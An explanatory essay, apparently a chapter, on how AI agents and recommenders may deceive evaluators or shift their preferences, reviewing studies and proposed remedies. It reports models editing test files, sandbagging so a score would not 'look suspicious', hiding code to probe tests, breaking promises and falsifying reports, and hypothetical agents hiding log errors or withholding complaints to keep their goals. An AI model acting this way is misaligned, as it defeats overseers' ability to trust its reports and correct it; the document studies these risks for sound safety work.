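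A single manager can't be split into exposed and held-out groups for comparison. Held-out users are also an imperfect baseline once a system is widespread, because they talk to people who use it and read what those people write.

A panel, in which the same people answer the same questions over months or years, can reveal slow changes without a held-out group, but it can't easily show what caused them. For the manager whose standards would have drifted anyway, a panel would record the whole seven-point change, not just the four points the agent caused.

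The remaining option is to model how people would have changed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this before a company releases a recommender. The researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. They assume a rule that links preferences to choices, which lets the network estimate unobserved preferences and predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. Their baseline, which they call "natural preference shifts", is how preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random.

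Let xₜ be the item a user chooses at step t, uₜ the user's preferences at that step, and nₜ the preferences the same user would have had under the baseline. The value of an item is the product of the preferences and the item's features. The distance from the baseline is then

D = Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − nₜ · xₜ]

where E is an average over the ways events could unfold. D is large when people value what they chose much more than they would have if the recommender hadn't influenced them.

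Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. These users were more predictable when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. The table shows the total value of users' choices by three standards, along with D, which is the first value minus the third. The penalised recommenders also earned reward for choices that scored well by users' original and natural preferences.

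| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By original preferences | By natural preferences | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Plans many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Plans one step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Plans many steps ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

A company that measured only engagement would pick the unpenalised recommender that plans many steps ahead. But its users' choices had negative value when judged by the preferences the users would otherwise have developed.

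These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, while a real auditor would have to rely on the neural network's estimates. The network correctly ranked the penalised version of the long-range recommender above the unpenalised one. But its estimates imply a D of only 3.53 for the unpenalised version, compared with the true 8.58, so they understate the shift by more than half.

Real people would be harder to model. The researchers say that changes in people's preferences may depend on their beliefs about the world, so modeling those changes could require much more data. They also say the rule linking preferences to choices would be difficult to specify. A random feed also only roughly approximates life without a recommender.

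### Judging whether a change was legitimate

Even a perfect baseline shows only how far the system moved people, and the move may have been good for them. Better measurement may not help, because welcome and unwelcome influence can have the same formal structure, as with the AI trainer and the conspiracy theories. A DR-MDP does not record whether the system lied, gave good reasons or had permission. Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that the right standard for judging a system "may sometimes be unidentifiable" from this structure alone.

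Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state the person could be in. In an earlier example, both the original and the influenced person preferred the system to do nothing, so an auditor could condemn the influence from the scores alone. Bob's two versions disagree, so an auditor has to decide whose preferences should count.

Falsified logs rarely raise this problem, because the manager would normally want an accurate log under either standard. When preferences have changed, an auditor can examine the methods the system used, since posts and messages usually leave a record. But reading that record isn't always enough. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, language models that read the conversations often missed the subtler harmful behaviour.

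### When changed preferences are easier to detect

Changing the preferences of a large population is difficult to hide. It takes time, and it can show up in surveys, purchases and votes, which outsiders can study without access to the system. A company comparing groups of 20,000 randomly chosen users could detect a shift of about 0.03 standard deviations, which no individual would notice.

A perfect sensor deception might leave no trace. ARC imagines a robber who replaces the diamond in a vault with an atom-for-atom replica, so no later measurement of the vault's contents could reveal the theft. ARC hopes that a model's internal reasons for predicting a diamond would still differ in such a case, but says there is a good chance that finding such explanations will prove impossible.

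Most deceptions leave some evidence that the deceiver doesn't control. If an agent hides a pipeline's bad records, for example, those records will eventually produce wrong bills, and customers will complain to people the agent doesn't control. A change in preferences may not lead to any complaints, because the people who changed may remain satisfied. To detect the change, the company could compare them with people the system hasn't affected, but if it didn't hold out a group when it released the system, it may no longer be able to find enough of them.

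If a system has millions of users and a held-out group for comparison, a shift in users' preferences may be easier to notice and trace than a well-made forgery, though no easier to judge. If an agent has only one manager, a false log is easier to expose than a shift in the manager's preferences, provided that someone can inspect the records without relying on the agent.

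## How does each kind of influence grow with capability?

How easily an auditor can detect influence depends partly on how capable the influencing system is. Some capabilities help more with one kind of influence than with the other.

| What improves | Effect on influencing beliefs | Effect on influencing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the grader | Shows which checks a false picture must pass | Shows which wants are worth changing |
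| Doing work the evaluator can't check | Leaves more room for a false picture | Little direct effect |
| Length of contact and memory | Keeps a story consistent, but gives more chances of exposure | Gives a change time to develop and pay off |
| Persuasive skill | Makes false reports more convincing | Makes a change cheaper |
| Doing the task honestly | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain |

The effect of honest ability is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the pipeline agent's repairs succeed with probability p. An agent that repairs honestly then averages 2 + 7.2p points, while one that hides its failed repairs always gets 9.2. Hiding failures therefore gains 7.2(1 − p) points, which is about 2.2 when 70% of repairs succeed and 0.07 when 99% do. Persuading the manager to tolerate faulty runs also gains less as p rises, because there are fewer faulty runs. But people tend to give more capable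 systems harder work, so the success rate on assigned work may not rise. Harder work is also harder to check, so the evaluator depends more on tests and reports.

Memory seems to help a system cater to users before it helps the system change them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 US college students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. A short profile of the user, distilled from the history, increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations, so a long context can have this effect without containing information about a real user. The study measured how models adapt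 to users, so it can't show whether users changed.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI systems don't tire, so they can continue a conversation for as long as the other person chooses and check in as often as works best.

### Sensitivity to the grader

To tailor its work to a grader, a system needs some idea of what the grader rewards and a tendency to act on that idea. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency reward-seeking. They measured it by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

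In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. To give models a new belief, the researchers trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented a claim as true. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one set of documents, the claim was that OpenAI's automatic code grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information, so the model being trained had no behaviour to imitate.

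One belief was not enough. A model that learns the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The researchers therefore gave another authority the opposite preference, and trained a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the result as

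Grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate_f(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, G is the grader, D is the other authority, and rate_f is the share of outputs with the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A negative gap means the model's outputs match the other authority's preference rather than the grader's.

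Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers often compare log-odds instead. If R₁ and R₂ are the two rates, the gap becomes

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

For rates of 80% and 30%, this is about 2.2.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 versions, one for each combination of three neutral features of coding style, six pairings of four authorities, and two directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

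Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against every other authority, while pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was strong on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other main evaluations. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the growth.

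The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. This time the documents set honesty against finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
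|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The late checkpoint was more dishonest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded dishonesty, and more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In the first case, it was dishonest 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards honesty had the larger effect.

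To validate the method, the researchers trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three main evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On the comprehensions feature, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points, but Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly.

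Training that rewarded editing test files, which is sensor tampering, also made these models more responsive to the grader's taste in code. But the gap measures sensitivity to the grader, not tampering. A model can have a gap of 86 points just by writing the code it thinks the grader likes, without altering what the grader sees or wants. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the method may fail on models that notice the implanted beliefs.

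Modelling a grader can help an AI deceive it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. None of this evidence shows a model trying to change what its grader wants.

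### Persuasion by size and training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether larger models persuade people better. They had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, then compared those people's opinions with a control group's on a scale from 0 to 100. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to the difference between the groups. Among models that commercial developers had trained further, each with its own methods, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

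Differences in training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

They also trained a reward model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion, and used it to choose among at least 12 replies. This added 2.3 points for open models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. This is selection in the sense used earlier, because the system picked replies for their predicted effect on people. The researchers built in this selection deliberately, but they showed that even a small model can become much more persuasive when its developers optimise for changed opinions. Giving models information about the person they were persuading never added more than one point.

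*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, and the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

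The models' advantage over debaters came largely from speed and volume. The models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

### Facts or values?

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure changes in beliefs and values separately, but their comparison of strategies offers some evidence.

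In the 2025 experiments, an instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, increasing persuasion by 2.3 points more than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, which invites people to reflect on their experiences. In the 2026 study, unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion.

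The claims didn't have to be true. The number of accurate claims explained less of the variation, 75%. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. In 2025, instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. However, telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, so false claims may be a by-product of making many claims.

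This suggests that much of the persuasion worked through beliefs about the world. A person can support a new policy after hearing 37 claims about it and still want the same things as before. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the number of arguments may also persuade people simply by making the case look strong. They didn't correct the false claims and then ask people again, so the results can't show how much of the change would survive a full-information check.

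### What deception and persuasion cost

An agent's best strategy can depend on its skills. Suppose, for example, that an agent tries a new deception on its evaluator in each evaluation, with a 1% chance of exposure each time. The chance of at least one exposure in n evaluations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% over 10 evaluations and 63% over 100.

If each exposure costs 100 points of approval, deception costs an average of 1 point per evaluation. Suppose that changing the evaluator's preferences instead costs 30 points once, in low scores while the agent argues its case, and then works at every later evaluation. If both strategies otherwise win the same approval, they break even after

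N = C / (q × L)

evaluations, where C is the one-off cost of changing preferences, q is the chance of exposure and L is the loss from exposure. Here N = 30 / (0.01 × 100) = 30.

| Assumption | Break-even number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30 |
| 5% chance of exposure | 6 |
| 0.1% chance of exposure | 300 |
| Exposure costs only 20 points | 150 |
| Changing preferences costs 90 points | 90 |
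| The attempt to change preferences has a 20% chance of costing another 100 points | 50 |
| The agent must persuade ten evaluators at 30 points each | 300 |

Better deception raises the break-even number by lowering q, while better persuasion reduces it by lowering C. If a system becomes twice as good at both, halving q and C, the break-even number stays at 30. General growth in capability therefore favours one strategy only if one skill grows faster than the other.

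The example may understate the risk that deception is exposed. If every past deception remains discoverable, with a 1% chance at each later evaluation, the chance of exposure passes 50% at the 12th evaluation instead of the 69th. The example may also overstate the work deception takes, because an agent that alters the logging software once doesn't have to forge each log.

The comparison certainly overstates the advantage of persuasion if preferences drift back. If the agent has to repeat the persuasion every m evaluations, with the same effort each time, persuasion takes less effort overall only when m is greater than N. With one evaluation a day and the original numbers, the change would have to last more than a month. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten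 months. These were short conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated ones would sustain the change.

### Do systems learn to change beliefs first?

Even simple systems may learn to change preferences without understanding people well, so this ability may not emerge later than the ability to falsify beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender, for example, learned by trial and error to polarise its simulated users, although it had no explicit model of their interests.

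Krueger and colleagues tested an even simpler learner. It received no inputs and learned only two numbers, its predictions for two random targets that both averaged zero. The best predictions were 0 and 0, but setting one of them above 0.5 made the other target easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training didn't teach the learner to exploit this, but population-based training, which copies the more successful learners, could. Selection led the learner to change what it was predicting, even though a learner with two adjustable numbers can't understand anything.

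Deception can be just as simple, as in the 2017 case of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Which kind of influence a system learns first therefore depends on its training as well as its ability. Training on single answers can reward a convincing falsehood immediately, while a recommender with a long optimisation horizon can gain reward from changes in users' interests without ever reporting on its own work.

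Capability still matters because a system may be unable to act on an incentive. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may lack the capacity or data to do so. Trial and error also requires many attempts. A recommender can experiment on millions of people, but an agent with one manager may get only a few tries, so it would need to understand that manager. The ladder may therefore describe deliberate persuasion of individuals better than gradual influence on large groups.

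### Would better sensors push systems towards preferences?

Developers can make logs, tests and cameras difficult to alter, but this might make changing the evaluator's preferences more attractive to an agent. Suppose the pipeline agent attempts repairs and hides the failures, so that the log never shows an error. Persuading the manager to accept errors then raises approval by only 0.7, from 9.2 to 9.9.

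Now suppose the log is perfectly reliable and the agent can't alter it. The manager gives 10 points after a successful repair. After a failed one, an unpersuaded manager gives 2 and a persuaded manager gives 9. Persuasion therefore adds 7(1 − p) points on average, where p is the fraction of repairs that succeed. That is 2.1 points if 70% succeed but only 0.35 if 95% do. In this example, a better log makes persuasion more rewarding when fewer than 90% of repairs succeed and less rewarding above that.

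Williams and colleagues' experiment provides weak evidence of such displacement. After the researchers filtered the training data, their booking assistant switched from lying to users to steering them away from booking. But filtering training data is different from hardening a sensor, and steering someone away from a booking may not change what they want in any lasting way.

There are also reasons to expect less displacement. An agent that can't alter the log can still make false statements about it or leave things out, and it may do so before it tries to change anyone's preferences. Studies of agents' reports found such false statements and omissions to be more common than tampering. Better sensors could even weaken persuasion that depends on false claims the evaluator can now check.

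None of these studies hardened a system's sensors and then measured whether the system began to change evaluators' preferences. The risk looks greatest when honest work often fails, the same person scores the system for months, and training rewards the system for the later scores.

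## Do remedies for one kind of influence work against the other?

Developers can try to protect an agent's log and reward function from interference, but Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get past most defences. They prefer to change what the agent maximises so that interference no longer raises its reward. In the causal diagrams, this means cutting a path from the agent's action to its reward. One such path runs through what the evaluator sees and another through what the evaluator wants, so cutting one may leave the other intact.

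### Rewards that a false picture can't raise

A history-based reward function takes as input every action and observation so far, rather than only the latest observation. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, it could reward the agent only for stepping up, then right, and stopping, which delivers the diamond, and give no reward after a detour to the tile that adds fakes. Everitt and colleagues show that such a reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task.

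They concede that this has little practical use as it stands, because anyone who knew the right steps could program them directly. A useful version has to recognise from the history that the task is complete, even if the agent did it in its own way. In the pipeline example, the manager would have to read all the agent's commands and notice that one of them deleted log lines.

A belief-based reward function, an idea from Bill Hibbard, scores the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. An agent that plans by predicting its future observations has reason to keep track of the real diamonds even with fake ones taped over its camera lens, because its view may clear later. A reward function based on this estimate can therefore count the real diamonds.

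The reward function must interpret the estimate correctly, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or the estimate won't contain that information. Retraining can also change how the agent's predictive model encodes its estimate. One version might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for this may gain by preventing the change, while an agent that plans as if its model will stay the same has no such incentive.

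Neither kind of reward protects the evaluator's preferences. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the original reward function can't penalize an agent after a new reward function has replaced it. A manager who has come to accept errors can read the whole history, or the agent's estimate that 5% of the records are wrong, and still give the run a score of 9.

### Allowing for what the evaluator can't see

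Standard RLHF treats a choice between two logs as a choice between the events behind them. Lang and colleagues examine modeling the evaluator's limited view instead. If developers know B, the evaluator's beliefs about what happened after seeing each log, they can look for a return function G whose average under those beliefs matches V, the value the evaluator gives each log. They then train the agent on G, which scores what happened rather than how it looked.

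But different return functions can produce the same V. In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the code that hides errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely and values both at 11. Values of 1 without the code and 21 with it have the same average, so they would lead to exactly the same choices. An agent trained on those values would add the code. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. They prove that even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B determine G only up to a constant and the ambiguity. In the NumPy task the ambiguity is zero, so the evaluator's choices reveal G.

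Lang and colleagues repeated their four experiments with the evaluator's beliefs built into the training. In both NumPy settings, the agent now chose the default installation, which the evaluator wanted and agents trained with standard RLHF had never selected. In the CUDA setting with a 10% chance of success, it correctly stopped after installing the drivers. In the CUDA setting with a 50% chance, it still hid its errors. The method found the best policy in three of the four settings, but the researchers attribute the CUDA success to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

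Developers would also have to know B, which differs from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in G if there is no ambiguity. If there is, some return functions that fit the choices can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF. As an alternative, they mention mixing a few expensive evaluations based on full observations with many cheap ones based on partial observations.

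The method assumes that the evaluator's return function is fixed. If an agent persuaded some evaluators to tolerate errors, developers using this method would take those evaluators' new choices as evidence that errors matter less.

### Planning by today's preferences

Developers can protect the reward function by having the agent judge all its plans by the reward function that applies when it makes them. If Θₖ is the setting at the time of planning, the agent maximises Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ). A pipeline agent that planned this way would give every future faulty run a score of 2, as the manager would today, so it would gain nothing by persuading the manager to give 9.

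Tomorrow, though, the agent will plan by tomorrow's setting. An agent that accounts for this may try to preserve today's setting so that its later actions serve the same goal. In the gridworld where the initial settings wrongly reward rocks, such an agent avoids the user who would correct the settings and keeps gathering rocks. A pipeline agent of this kind might withhold customers' complaints from a manager because the complaints could lead the manager to raise standards.

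Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it will follow its current settings forever. It has no reason to cause or prevent changes, so it doesn't avoid the user or alter the settings itself. After the user corrects the settings, it gathers diamonds as intended.

This result assumes that the setting affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A manager's preferences violate that assumption because managers act on what they want. A manager who stops minding errors might also stop pausing the pipeline for inspections. If the manager currently dislikes pauses, the agent could again gain by persuading the manager not to mind errors, even when it scores its plans by the manager's current preferences.

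### Learning preferences the agent can't influence

An agent can also treat the intended reward function as a fixed fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Corrupting the evidence then brings no reward and makes the agent less likely to discover the right goal. In the gridworld, this "direct learning" agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy.

The agent still has an incentive to gather information, which Everitt and colleagues warn could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. Designers must also specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and can't learn the relationship. If designers assume people give feedback rationally, the agent may misread feedback it has corrupted.

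A counterfactual agent avoids that requirement. It predicts what the reward function would have become if it had followed a harmless policy that the designers picked beforehand, and maximises that function. In the gridworld, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

If the manager's score for a faulty run would have drifted from 2 to 5 without the agent, a counterfactual agent uses 5, even if its persuasion has raised the score to 9. But it may also ignore a change the manager made for good reasons after reading the agent's honest analysis, because that change wouldn't have happened under the harmless policy.

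### When only one route is closed

These protections for preferences don't make a false log less rewarding, because a manager whose standards haven't changed still gives a high score to a run that looks clean. The table shows the pipeline agent's average nightly approval if repairs succeed seven times in ten and the agent uses only one method. The averages exclude the low scores the agent gets while it is still trying to persuade the manager.

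| What determines the score | Tries to repair | Hides errors | Persuades manager | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log and the manager's present wants | 7.0 | 9.2 | 9 | Hiding |
| The full history and the manager's present wants | 7.6 | 2 | 9 | Persuading |
| The log and the manager's original wants | 7.0 | 9.2 | 2 | Hiding |
| The full history and the manager's original wants | 7.6 | 2 | 2 | Repairing |

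Revealing the full history doesn't increase the reward for persuasion, but it makes persuasion the best choice by removing hiding, the only strategy with a higher reward. Holding only the preferences fixed leaves hiding as the best choice. Honest repair is the best choice only with both protections. The table assumes that the manager can understand the history.

Everitt and colleagues recommend combining remedies, for instance by giving belief-based rewards to an agent that plans as if its current reward function will last. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, neither kind of tampering would then be an instrumental goal. This result is theoretical and applies to an agent with one fixed intended task. They leave the development of practical algorithms to later work.

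### When preferences affect what happens next

A recommender that is rewarded for clicks has the same reward function before and after its user changes. If it plans with its current reward function, it will still try to collect clicks, and changing the user may be a good way to get them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans explain why remedies for reward function tampering don't transfer to recommenders. In reward function tampering, a hidden parameter determines how much a state is worth, whereas in a recommender, the user's hidden interests determine which state comes next, because they affect whether the user clicks.

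Several of the remedies assume that the hidden parameter has no such effect. A recommender can't satisfy this assumption, because its state includes a record of which recommendations succeeded, and without that record it would have nothing to learn from. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore rule out direct learning, counterfactual preferences and planning that anticipates changes in the reward function.

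Planning as if today's preferences will last doesn't need the assumption. But developers would have to build an explicit model of the user's interests and reward the recommender for the clicks that model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. They would also have to update the model when the user's interests change naturally, but not when the recommender causes the change. Without those updates, a user who became interested in politics independently would still see little about it.

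The argument shows only that the theoretical guarantees no longer apply, so the remedies may still work. Part of the problem comes from using clicks as the reward. If developers replace clicks with an estimate of what the user wants, they can again compare that estimate with what the user would have wanted without the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this for simulated users in 2022, though their estimates understated how much those users' preferences had shifted.

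### Objectives for people who change

Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives for systems whose users can change. Five of them are attempts to avoid unwanted influence:

- **Natural shifts** scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system.
- **Constrained real-time reward** scores each step by the person's preferences at the time, but allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been without the system.
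- **Myopic reward** counts only the next score.
- **Privileged reward** uses one version of the person's preferences throughout, because the developers have decided that it is the right one.
- **ParetoUD** allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. From these, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off.

The table applies four of these to earlier examples: Bob before his conversion, the man who wants to be a poet but would hate it, a reader who would be disillusioned by clickbait, and the tired woman with an AI trainer.

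| Objective | Bob | Would-be poet | News reader | Tired woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Show clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Show clickbait | Leave her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Leave her alone |

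The natural shifts objective fails the poet because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, and that ambition favours the plan that makes him miserable. With a privileged reward, the outcome depends on which views the developers choose to privilege. Choosing Bob's natural views would protect him, but if they chose the views he would hold as a conspiracy theorist, the system would convert him.

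The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid the harm in every case, but only by doing nothing, since ordinary news counts as inaction. Bob's scores show why ParetoUD allows so little. With his natural views, Bob scores three steps of inaction at 3 × 10 = 30. He scores seeing one conspiracy theory and then stopping at −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, so ParetoUD rejects it. Each further conspiracy theory lowers his total by another 110, so no plan containing one can pass.

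As a conspiracy theorist, Bob would value the same plan at 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 and inaction at −300. He would prefer the plan, but he can't veto inaction, because inaction is the standard every plan has to meet. The tired woman's case has the same scores, so ParetoUD forbids the trainer even one nudge. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should reconsider whether to build a system that can do nothing unambiguously good.

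ParetoUD does permit some influence. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three. ParetoUD selects this plan, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. The rule compares outcomes using people's own scores, so it can permit frightening someone if every version of that person prefers the outcome.

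Carroll and colleagues' θ includes beliefs, so the constrained objective would also stop an agent from deceiving its evaluator. But it would prohibit honest evidence too, such as an independent check of the records, because the manager wouldn't have had that accurate belief without the agent.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Some remedies could work against both kinds of influence because they break the link between an action and the feedback on that action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

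Suppose the pipeline agent is equally likely to choose repair or tampering. The supervisor gives repair a score of 8 and tampering a 2, but tampering adds 10 to any score recorded that night. In ordinary training, repair earns 8 and tampering earns 12, so the agent learns to tamper. In decoupled training, the agent tampers on half the nights regardless of which action it asks about. This adds an average of 5 to both scores, so questions about repair average 13 and questions about tampering average 7, the same six-point gap as in the supervisor's own scores.

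Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering. In REALab, the 3D world where movable blocks determine the agent's reward, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. Without a correction for how often the agent asked about each action, the Q-learning version could converge on tampering. The approval in these experiments came from a program that always judged actions correctly.

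One motivating example for decoupling is an assistant that could make its user rate everything higher. Decoupling removes the incentive for that kind of influence on preferences, but it is less reliable when persuasion is selective, as with the manager who became lenient only about faulty runs.

To see why, suppose persuading the manager raises that night's score by 10 only if the question is about persuasion. If the agent persuades on a fraction q of nights, the average score is 2 + 10q on questions about persuasion and stays at 8 on questions about repair. Training then discourages persuasion when q is below 0.6 but reinforces it when q is above 0.6, so an agent that already persuades often would learn to do so more.

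### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted supervisors

Decoupled approval also limits how far ahead the agent plans. The agent maximises approval for one action at a time, and the supervisor has to consider the long-term consequences. Farquhar and colleagues' 2025 proposal, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, divides the work in the same way. The proposal differs from the myopic reward in Carroll and colleagues' table, where the score reflects only a person's immediate reaction. A supervisor who could foresee that clickbait would disillusion readers would disapprove of it, even though it gets a click today.

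The approach discourages long plans to make evaluators easier to please, because later generosity doesn't count towards the approval of earlier actions. But it relies on the supervisor's foresight. Uesato and colleagues' theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to judge each action accurately. Decoupling protects the supervisor's answers from tampering but doesn't correct mistaken ones, so a supervisor who misunderstands an action can still approve it despite its harm, or reject a good strategy whose benefits are hard to see.

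Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives in 2022. Under these objectives, the agent gets credit for effects that reach its reward through permitted causal paths, such as doing better work, but not for effects that pass through the user's preferences. In principle, developers could also exclude the direct path from the agent's action to the log.

An agent that gets no credit for changing people may still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues explain that this approach assumes such side effects are generally less harmful than deliberate influence. But they add that Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender suggests the assumption often fails in realistic settings.

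### Can a remedy allow teaching and therapy?

People use tutors and therapists partly because they want to change. A remedy that holds users to their original preferences, or to those they would have developed without the system, can prevent the changes they wanted. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences directly, which their framework doesn't yet allow. A student could then approve of coming to enjoy mathematics but object to becoming dependent on the tutor.

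Asking in advance doesn't settle every case. In one of their examples, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it follows her earlier wishes over her present ones. If developers train it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly. Following the earlier instruction would avoid that, but it would also override her if she has changed her mind for her own reasons.

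Far-sighted approval allows more welcome influence than a rule against all change, because a supervisor can approve a lesson or an exercise plan based on its expected effect on the person. The result still depends on whom the system asks and when. The tired woman, for example, objects to nudges before she exercises but not afterward.
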